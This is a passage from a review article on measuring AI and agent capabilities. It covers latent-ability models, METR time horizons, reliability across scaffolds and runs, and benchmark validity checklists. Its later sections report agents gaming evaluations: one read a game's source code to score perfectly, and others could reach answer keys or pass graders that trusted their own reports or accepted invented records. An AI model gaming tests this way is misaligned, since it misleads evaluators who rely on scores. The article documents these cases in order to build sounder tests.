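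An exploratory analysis lets the data determine all the loadings, so it doesn't test a theory specified in advance. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers first decide which benchmarks measure which ability, then test whether the data fit.

### What these models assume

All these models assume that a small number of abilities can account for the results. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) questions this for planning. It starts with a model in which one ability governs every task in a planning benchmark, then argues for two abilities instead.

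The measurement model also assumes local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are fixed, the result on one task tells us nothing more about the result on another. Two repair tasks that need the same software library violate this assumption, because an agent that cannot install the library fails both. The second failure adds little evidence, but the measurement model counts it in full and so overstates the precision of the ability estimate. Steps within a single run depend on one another even more strongly, so evaluators usually treat the whole run as one item.

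The models also assume measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chances whatever group they belong to. In the notation of *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025),

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of scores X, ξ is the latent ability and g is the group. Burden's example of a violation is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test. The dog has some intelligence, but it cannot read.

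Invariance often fails when researchers give language models tests designed for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which language models answered a Big Five personality questionnaire, and factor analysis of their answers did not recover the five traits. The paper also cites a study by Xie and colleagues in which scores shifted by 5% to 20% when researchers translated the questions. A language model's "extraversion" on such a questionnaire is therefore hard to compare with a person's.

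Finally, factor analysis treats the test-takers as a sample from a population. This assumption is easy to accept for schoolchildren in one country, but it is much less clear what population a set of commercial language models represents.

### Testing constructs in language models

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that covers skills from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Scores on the different parts tended to rise and fall together, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the factors accounted for and was moderately related to the language models' parameter counts (R² = 0.47). David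 Ilić and Gilles Gignac had found a similar factor in 591 models in 2024 and called it artificial general ability. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, which is a design choice and not an ability.

Kearns then revised the factor model to let size influence the factors directly and to relate ability to score by a logistic curve instead of a straight line. The revised model had three main factors instead of one dominant one, and they explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance. The first was strongest in counting and simple parsing, the second in sarcasm and common-sense judgement, and the third in tracking changes over many steps.

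Kearns concludes that including size exposed the general factor as an illusion, but the thesis's own results suggest that the shape of the curve broke it up. A version with the logistic curve and without size found nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This should worry anyone who hopes to infer the number of abilities from the data, since a technical choice about the curve changed the answer.

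Kearns also tested whether the new factors could predict scores on a part of the benchmark left out of the analysis. Their average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the main rival method, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.64). Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores, so the thesis does not try to meet Borsboom's standard.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a clear failure of discriminant validity in simulated survey responses. It had 37 language models answer questionnaires in the role of human respondents, then compared correlations between different subscales with correlations inside each subscale. On average, 67% of the subscale pairs were too closely related to count as separate by the usual threshold. In the response logs, a model told to play a hardworking employee tended to answer every question about work in the same direction, even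 where the questionnaire was meant to separate different kinds of performance, which may partly explain the result.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a latent-ability model to put results from dozens of benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The method resembles the two-parameter model, with whole benchmarks in place of individual tasks. Each AI model has one capability value, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic curve relates these values to the model's score on the benchmark.

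This lets evaluators compare AI models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model has results only on benchmark A and a new one only on benchmark B. If several other models took both, their results show how much harder B is, so evaluators can place the old and new models' scores on the same scale. Long-run comparisons depend on such links because strong models soon score close to 100% on old benchmarks.

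The index has one dimension by design. If a company improves only a model's coding, the model's general capability value still rises, by an amount that depends on how many coding benchmarks the index includes. The index is useful for tracking broad progress, but it is weak evidence about any particular skill, and we can't tell from the curve whether "general capability" causes the scores or summarizes them.

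### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems work autonomously, puts agents on a scale of human working time. It asks skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates how long they would need. It then fits a curve for each agent:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and β sets how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because it has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone. Difficulty in this model comes from human times, whereas a Rasch model would estimate it from the agents' own results.

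The task length at which the agent passes with some other probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which for 80% comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. If β is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 2.5 hours. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is one sixteenth, or about 38 minutes. The gap is so large because the curve runs on a logarithmic scale, where success falls with each doubling of task length and not with each added hour. A claim that an agent "can do 10-hour tasks" would therefore mislead anyone who needs it to succeed four times out of five.

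In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted these curves. The old procedure penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). Few tasks were long enough to show where the strongest agents' success dropped below half, so a flatter curve crossed that point at a longer task length. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

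The same analysis showed how much the remaining assumptions matter. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve and pushed its midpoint outwards. A measure of ability should not fall when performance strictly improves. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, though most of these results stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

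*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. Even the estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 had a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of its main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

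Human time is also a noisy measure of difficulty. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true task length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses within a factor of four. An extremely long recorded time is probably an overestimate. METR's rough correction for this would cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, so even perfect human times would not solve the problem. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passes about a third on every run, fails about a third on every run, and has mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all of the difficulty, GPT-5 would have a roughly even chance on each of these tasks.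 With six runs per task, it would then pass every run or fail every run on only about 3% of them, rather than about two thirds. The horizon is thus a reasonable average across METR's tasks, but a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular two-hour job.

### Item response models on agent benchmarks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, fitted Rasch models to four benchmarks for coding agents, including SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real issues in open-source software. The models reached an AUC between 0.916 and 0.945. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar AUC of 0.937 for its own data on agent tasks.

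These figures overstate the models' performance, because in both cases the researchers tested the models on the same results they used to fit them. Much of the success may also come from differences in task difficulty. When Ge and colleagues predicted the results of new agents on SWE-bench Verified, a baseline that used only each task's average pass rate scored 0.852.

A harder test was to predict results on a benchmark left out of the fit, with difficulty estimated from the content of the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro and GSO, the best values were 0.696 and 0.743, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for a baseline that used only each language model's past success rate. Latent ability measured on some coding benchmarks therefore helps somewhat in predicting results on another, but the researchers must still estimate the new tasks' difficulty, and their estimates are coarse.

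Ge and colleagues also examined what makes a task difficult. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings of the problem statement alone predicted results with an AUC of 0.786. Adding information about the code base, the reference solution and the tests that grade the answer raised the AUC to 0.845. Some of the difficulty from these sources may be a legitimate part of repairing software, since the agent has to understand the code. But if a task is hard because its tests check for something the instructions never mentioned, that has little to do with skill. The Rasch model combines both kinds of difficulty into one number. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot establish what causes the difficulty.

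### What a good fit cannot show

Exam boards can calibrate a question on thousands of students, but *CWE-bench* had 11 agents. Larger samples of language models exist, but many of the models are near-copies. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Companies may also release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the models in use change within months. A task's estimated difficulty may therefore depend on which models happened to be available.

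A sample of this kind can also make separate abilities look like one. In a group of children aged 4 to 12, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. A factor model would find one strong factor, even though no common ability lies behind the two. Separate abilities in language models could likewise improve together because each generation tends to have more computing power, more data and more training on code and mathematics than the last.

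Even with a large and varied sample, a statistical model could fit the data well and measure the wrong thing. If half of a benchmark's tasks had leaked into training data, and larger language models memorised them better, a statistical model with one ability might predict the results very well, but that ability would be largely memory. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* warns that fitted difficulty can include how strict the grader is and how familiar the task is, while fitted ability can include the quality of the scaffold. Better statistics on the same data would not separate these influences, because the data contain only passes and failures.

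Borsboom's definition is about causes, so the best evidence would come from changing the ability and observing the scores. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, but AI researchers can give one of two identical language models extra practice at repairing software. If its repair scores rose and its scores on a history test did not, that would support the claim that repair skill affects the repair scores. The practice might instead have taught it the format of the test, so the researchers would also need to test it on repair tasks that look quite different. Kearns suggests a more direct experiment in which researchers alter the parts of a neural network that have been linked to a capability and see which scores change.

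## Reliability across tasks, scaffolds and runs

A latent-ability model cannot separate a language model's skill from the scaffold's help if researchers have run each language model in only one scaffold. They have to run the same language models in other scaffolds and compare the results. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps them plan such comparisons and estimate how far a result would hold under other conditions. It quantifies the generalisation step in Kane's argument.

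### What the score describes

The evaluator first names what is being measured. For agents, this is usually either the language model or the system, meaning the model plus its scaffold. An airline buying a finished customer service agent cares about the system, while a company planning to build its own scaffold cares about the model, as does anyone claiming that one model is better at programming than another.

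Next, the evaluator lists the facets, which are the conditions of measurement that could have been different. For agents, these are usually tasks, scaffolds and runs. The evaluator also decides how widely the result should apply, for example to all repair tasks of a certain kind and all scaffolds in common use. An object's average score over that whole range is its universe score, which nobody can observe directly.

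The evaluator then divides the variation in scores into variance components. If several models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffolds, the components are:

- *Model variance*: some models do better than others on average.
- *Task variance* and *scaffold variance*: some tasks are harder for every model, and some scaffolds help every model.
- *Model-task variance*: some models do unusually well on tasks that other models find hard.
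- *Model-scaffold variance*: a scaffold helps some models more than others.
- *Task-scaffold variance*: a scaffold helps on some tasks and gets in the way on others.
- *Residual variance*: everything else, including chance differences between runs.

Whether a variance component counts as error depends on the claim. An easy task raises every model's score, so it can't change their order if they all attempt it. A scaffold that suits one model better than another can change the order, so model-scaffold variance is error in a ranking of models. That variance is part of the signal in a ranking of systems, because the airline is paying partly for a good fit between model and scaffold.

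### From variances to a coefficient

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agent leaderboards. For n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, their coefficient for ranking models is

Eρ² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_t + σ²_MS/n_s + σ²_R/(n_t × n_s))

where σ²_M is the model variance, σ²_MT the model-task variance, σ²_MS the model-scaffold variance and σ²_R the residual. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' scores in the evaluation and their universe scores.

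Suppose the four variances are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.29. The first three are invented. The last comes from the statistical model, which predicts the log-odds of a pass, because a logistic curve has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, the denominator is 1 + 0.02 + 0.25 + 0.03, and the reliability is about 0.77. Other designs give:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
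|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.86 |

Doubling the number of tasks barely reduces the error, because the largest part of it, 0.25, comes from the scaffolds and doesn't change with more tasks. Doubling the number of scaffolds halves that part and requires no more runs than doubling the tasks.

For a ranking of systems, the formula becomes

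Eρ² = (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS) / (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS + (σ²_MT + σ²_TS + σ²_R)/n_t)

where σ²_S is the scaffold variance and σ²_TS the task-scaffold variance. If these are 0.5 and 1, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.95. The same set of tasks can therefore rank systems very reliably and models only moderately well.

A claim about a model's absolute score needs a stricter coefficient. A company might deploy any agent that passes 80% of its tasks, and an unusually easy set of tasks could lift a weak agent above that threshold without changing any ranking. The stricter coefficient therefore also includes task variance and scaffold variance as error. If the task variance is 6, the design with 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds has a reliability of only 0.59 for the models' absolute scores.

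Hardy and colleagues estimate the variances with a generalised linear mixed model, which handles pass-or-fail results and leaderboards with many missing combinations. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, shows how evaluators can use models of this kind to divide up the variance in benchmark results and estimate how difficult each item is. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the NIST report's examples were 22 language models on three sets of questions, so the report supports the statistical method but does not test it on agents.

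### Results from 22 agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Of these, 29,923 came from nine benchmarks on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The researchers counted a language model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models. The other 13 benchmarks came from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks, and the researchers used them to check their results on combining benchmarks.

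For the nine Princeton benchmarks, the median estimates were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Model-scaffold pairs | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
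| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Every benchmark ranks systems with a reliability of 0.935 or above. For ranking models, reliability ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise it only slightly, with the largest gain, 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, already has 300 tasks, and more would hardly raise its reliability.

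Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similar the models' rankings are under two scaffolds on the same tasks. It was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947).

On most of the benchmarks, inter-scaffold reliability is close to the reliability for models. This suggests that the figures for models describe single-scaffold rankings. If so, averaging over two scaffolds would raise reliability on Online-Mind2Web from 0.15 to about 0.26, which is still poor.

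Scaffolds also affected which tasks a system solved. The combined analysis of the nine benchmarks gave an 84% probability that task-scaffold variance was larger than task-model variance. Two scaffolds can therefore have similar total scores but succeed on different tasks. A developer who picks a scaffold by its total score may pick the wrong one for their task.

Absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and for several benchmarks their reliability stayed near zero even in projections with more tasks. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not have enough signal to support reliable absolute scores. That is a problem for any policy that takes effect when a model's score crosses a fixed threshold.

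Some of the estimates rest on little data. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has two scaffolds and 14 model-scaffold pairs for 13 models, so only one model can have run in both. That is too little data to tell how much scaffolds change the order of the 13 models, so the figure of 0.375 depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models ran in both scaffolds.

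SciCode's high reliability also calls for caution, because every model solved fewer than 10% of its tasks. On the log-odds scale, the gap between solving one of the 65 tasks and solving five is as wide as the gap between solving 50% and 84%. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that when many models score very low, reliability comes out higher on this scale than on the ordinary score scale.

Another problem with treating scaffolds as a random sample from a wider population is that developers choose them, and often design them together with the benchmark. Most of the comparisons in these data are between a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark, so the estimates may reflect that contrast more than differences among scaffolds in general. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the leading models are nearly equal, even an excellent test will rank them unreliably,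 though it could easily separate a more varied group. The study therefore supports its general conclusion, that models are harder to rank than systems, better than it supports the figure for any one benchmark.

### Adding benchmarks instead of tasks

Evaluators can treat the benchmark as another facet when they want to know which model is best at agent tasks in general. A model may do unusually well on one benchmark, and adding tasks from other benchmarks would average out that advantage, while adding more tasks from the same benchmark would not.

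Hardy and colleagues' average estimates for the combined data show how large the effect is. The model variance was about 0.61. The variance from models suiting particular benchmarks was 0.27, the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds was 0.13, and the variance from models suiting a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark was 0.30. With one scaffold, and so many tasks that task error disappears, a single benchmark gives

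0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) ≈ 0.47

With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 each shrink to about 0.03, giving 0.76. The researchers' own projections, which include task error and hold the total number of tasks fixed, rise from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Running the full set of nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project comparable reliability for about $19,000 if evaluators spread the tasks evenly. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. When the researchers repeatedly drew 15 tasks at random from each benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.932 with the full ranking, but the top model was the same in only 83% of the draws. A cheap evaluation like this is good enough to sort models into rough groups, but it is a weak basis for deciding which model is best.

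Combined reliability depends on which benchmarks are included as well as how many. Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced it more than removing any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench Hard separated the models unusually well. A large collection of noisy benchmarks could be less reliable than a small one that includes a test like this.

Hardy and colleagues compared the combined ranking with four outside agent benchmarks, after removing the Princeton benchmarks that overlapped with them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Their estimates of the models' underlying performance had an average τ of 0.789 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Ignoring ties, this means the estimates agreed with the outside rankings on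 about 89% of pairs, and the simple average agreed on about 73%.

The comparison favoured Hardy and colleagues' method on all four benchmarks, but it involved only 6, 7, 7 and 20 models, and all four intervals for the difference included zero. They describe the result as convergent evidence and say it does not prove that agents have a single general capability.

### How much scaffolds change the results

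Several studies have measured scaffold effects directly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's result by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The comparison used three scaffolds, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Two models are too few to estimate model-scaffold variance, but these shifts are larger than many of the leaderboard gaps that people treat as meaningful.

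Changes to scaffolds also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold in a later version of its SWE-bench Verified test and reran key models, and it reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that their performance improved significantly. A reader who compared an old model's score from the earlier version with a new model's score from the later one would mistake some of that improvement for a difference between the models.

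The company that hosts a model can affect its score even more. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA questions through 15 providers. Some providers' versions scored around 80% and others below 40%, partly because of cut-off replies and wrongly transmitted settings. A cut-off reply is a fault, so evaluators should fix it or change provider rather than average scores across providers as they might across scaffolds.

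In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in all four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. A model's score changed by up to 0.267 between scaffolds. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4o tying with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and coming last in another. Scaffolds accounted for 2.9% of the variance in results and models for 0.8%.

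These results suggest that a scaffold might reorder the models on τ-bench, but the samples were too small to show whether it did. Each combination had one run on each of 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that none of the differences was statistically significant and that chance variation between single runs was about as large as the spread they observed.

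A much larger study found that scaffolds had a small effect on average, but that the effect differed greatly between scaffolds. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to the model in a separate call, and then combines the answers.

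The map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such opposite shifts nearly cancel when averaged across models, so scaffold variance can be small even when variance from the model-scaffold interaction is large enough to reverse a ranking.

The likely cause is that map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the model answered an open-ended question instead. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between the two formats changed safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks, although the two formats also needed different graders. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have concluded that map-reduce makes models less safe, when part of the effect came from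 the change in question format.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show that composite safety scores are unreliable, since it includes values that most testers would call good. Reliability remains almost unknown despite the 60,112 responses, because they came from only six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that a composite score should not decide whether a company deploys a model, and recommends testing each configuration separately. The differences between models support this advice as much as the coefficient does.

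### Running the same agent again

Hardy and colleagues' data contain few repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so chance differences between runs are mixed in with the rest of the residual. This does not undermine their coefficients, because run-to-run differences and the rest of the residual both count as error in a ranking. But evaluators cannot use the study to estimate how much repeated runs would help.

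Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient:

ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w)

where σ²_b is the variance between questions and σ²_w is the variance between runs on the same question. On the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% and had an ICC of 0.304. GPT-5 with web search scored 44.2% and had an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent.

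Their own figures, however, suggest that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o. The variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5, which implies that the variance between runs on the same question was about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, or about twice as high. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed nearly every question, so its results differed little from one question to another. An agent that passed every question 95% of the time would have an ICC of zero for the same reason, even though it would be very consistent.

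This ICC treats differences between questions as the signal, so it describes how well a single run separates hard questions from easy ones for a particular agent, not how well the test separates agents. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. That advice is therefore unsafe, and evaluators would do better to report the variance between runs directly.

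The data are still useful for deciding how to spend a budget. If an evaluator runs n questions T times each, the variance of the average score is

σ²_b/n + σ²_w/(n × T)

For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest questions, one run of each gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Running each question 64 times reduces it only to about 8, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few questions. Running 104 similar questions once each would reduce it to about 5, with a sixteenth as many runs as the 64-run design. Adding questions is therefore more efficient than repeating runs if the claim is about questions of this kind in general, but only repeated runs help if the claim is about these 26 questions.

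Repeated runs are also necessary when consistency is part of the construct, as in τ-bench's pass^k. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on five trade-record extraction tasks, running each task 10 times. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same average score, 0.930 and 0.924 out of 1, but GPT-5's lowest score in any run was 0, while Haiku's was 0.787. A company that needed every extraction to be usable would probably prefer Haiku, but it would have no reason to if it saw only the averages.

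Variation that looks random can also have a specific cause. GPT-4o either solved or completely failed one of these tasks, so Zhang and colleagues ran it 30 more times and read the records. GPT-4o changed a mistaken request for page 0 of the data in all 14 successful runs and in none of the 16 failures. A variance decomposition would count this variation as residual, but a developer could fix the problem, and an evaluator could describe it as a weakness in recovering from errors.

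### Reliable rankings of the wrong thing

The main objection to this approach is that a ranking can be reliable without being valid. Hardy and colleagues accept this, and write that their coefficients do not show whether a ranking matches any underlying capability. They see the uncertainty about whether a score describes the model or the system as a problem of construct validity.

In their own data, τ-bench Airline ranks systems with a reliability of 0.944, yet Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. A wrong answer key penalises the same good behaviour every time, so it can make a ranking more stable. The data for this benchmark also seem to include the scaffold whose worked examples contained test tasks. If that leak raised the scores of systems with this scaffold, the advantage would count as signal in the coefficient for systems.

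Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, the source of their extraction tasks. An agent has to fetch records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. In the original version, the scaffold did nearly all of this. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The original grader checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own report on it, so it gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

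An analysis using generalisability theory would have revealed the first problem. When the researchers ran seven models in the original scaffold on one of the tasks, every model submitted identical data, so the variance between models and the reliability for ranking them were both zero. The analysis would not have revealed the second problem, because the original grader could have ranked agents very reliably by neatness if some had consistently written neater reports than others.

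Zhang and colleagues then made the models do the work themselves and compared their submissions with the true records. Average scores across the eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974. This version is also flawed, because the two models that scored zero did so at least partly by failing to submit the records in a usable form. Submitting usable records may be a fair thing to test in an agent, but it is a different skill from coping with an unreliable data service.

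These cases limit what a high reliability coefficient can establish. A low one supports a firmer conclusion because, under the theory's usual assumptions, a score's correlation with anything outside the test cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For ranking models on Online-Mind2Web, reliability is 0.148, so the limit is about 0.38. A ranking from one scaffold is therefore poor evidence about which model is better at using the web, whatever the benchmark measures.

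## Validity as a property of the test environment

Generalisability theory estimates whether an agent's passes would recur with other tasks or scaffolds, but not whether the agent passed by doing the tasks as intended. Several research groups have therefore proposed conditions that the test environment must meet before anyone interprets a score.

### Why agent tests need conditions of their own

A model that answers multiple-choice questions may have memorised the answers in training, but during the test it can only choose an option. An agent that runs code may also be able to find the answer key or alter the program that grades it. NIST considers agent tests especially hard to protect because running code gives an agent many more unintended ways to pass a task.

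An agent can get an invalid score without any plan to deceive. *Kepler* (2026) describes agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover. One agent looked around its working directory, read all 2,172 lines of the game's code, and got a perfect score on a game it had never worked out. The researchers then moved the game files out of the agents' workspaces, which made such accidents less likely. The agents could still read other parts of the computer, so the researchers also search each run's records for signs that an agent accessed the game files.

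None of this was visible in the score. An item response model would have produced a high ability estimate from it, and repeated runs could easily have given the same score.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues built their checklist from 17 widely used agent benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader marks a task as solved if and only if the agent solved it. Each condition can fail in two directions, so there are four kinds of error.

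| Condition | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A capable agent cannot solve the task | Limits on access to the websites in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, stopped agents from finishing tasks |
| Task validity | An agent without the capability can solve it | KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, left correct answers in memory that agents could reach |
| Outcome validity | The grader passes work that does not solve the task | Incorrect fixes can pass the tests for 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified |
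| Outcome validity | The grader fails work that does solve it | Changes to live websites broke the grading of some tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer |

Ten of the 43 items concern task validity. Under these items, developers should, for example, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers away from the agent, and provide an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. Another 20 concern outcome validity and depend on the type of grader. A grader that compares final states should also check things that the agent had no reason to change, and developers who use a language model as a grader should show that it agrees with people. The other 13 items cover reporting, including estimates of how much any remaining flaw affects the scores.

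Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how much the flaws could change scores. Gaps in KernelBench's tests had inflated the rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points. Loose grading in WebArena inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. In the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser, 13 of 46 problems had broken, and the researchers say this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure holds only if the agent would have solved every broken problem, so it is probably an upper limit.

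The KernelBench figure comes from code that an AI system had already written and that researchers had reported as correct. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could score, but not whether any agent on the leaderboard had done so.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable web applications. For one type of attack, the grader counted signs of an attempt as success, which inflated results by 32.5 points. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a fault, and they found an unintended way to pass. Fixing this lowered success rates by 10%.

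Developers have begun to use the checklist on new benchmarks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts, which the developers then removed. A separate agent now computes each score on data that the tested agent cannot see.

Task validity and outcome validity are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The checklist treats the SWE-Lancer flaw as a failure of task validity because the developers did not keep the agent away from the tests. By the definitions, however, it is a failure of outcome validity, because the grader reported success when the agent had solved nothing. The do-nothing agent in the airline test is similarly hard to classify. When the grader's files are in the agent's environment, a single flaw can violate both conditions.

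The "if and only if" in both conditions is also too strict if taken literally. Under a Rasch model, an agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty fails half the time. The conditions make more sense as a requirement that nothing except the capability makes a pass much more or less likely.

### What an attacking program can score

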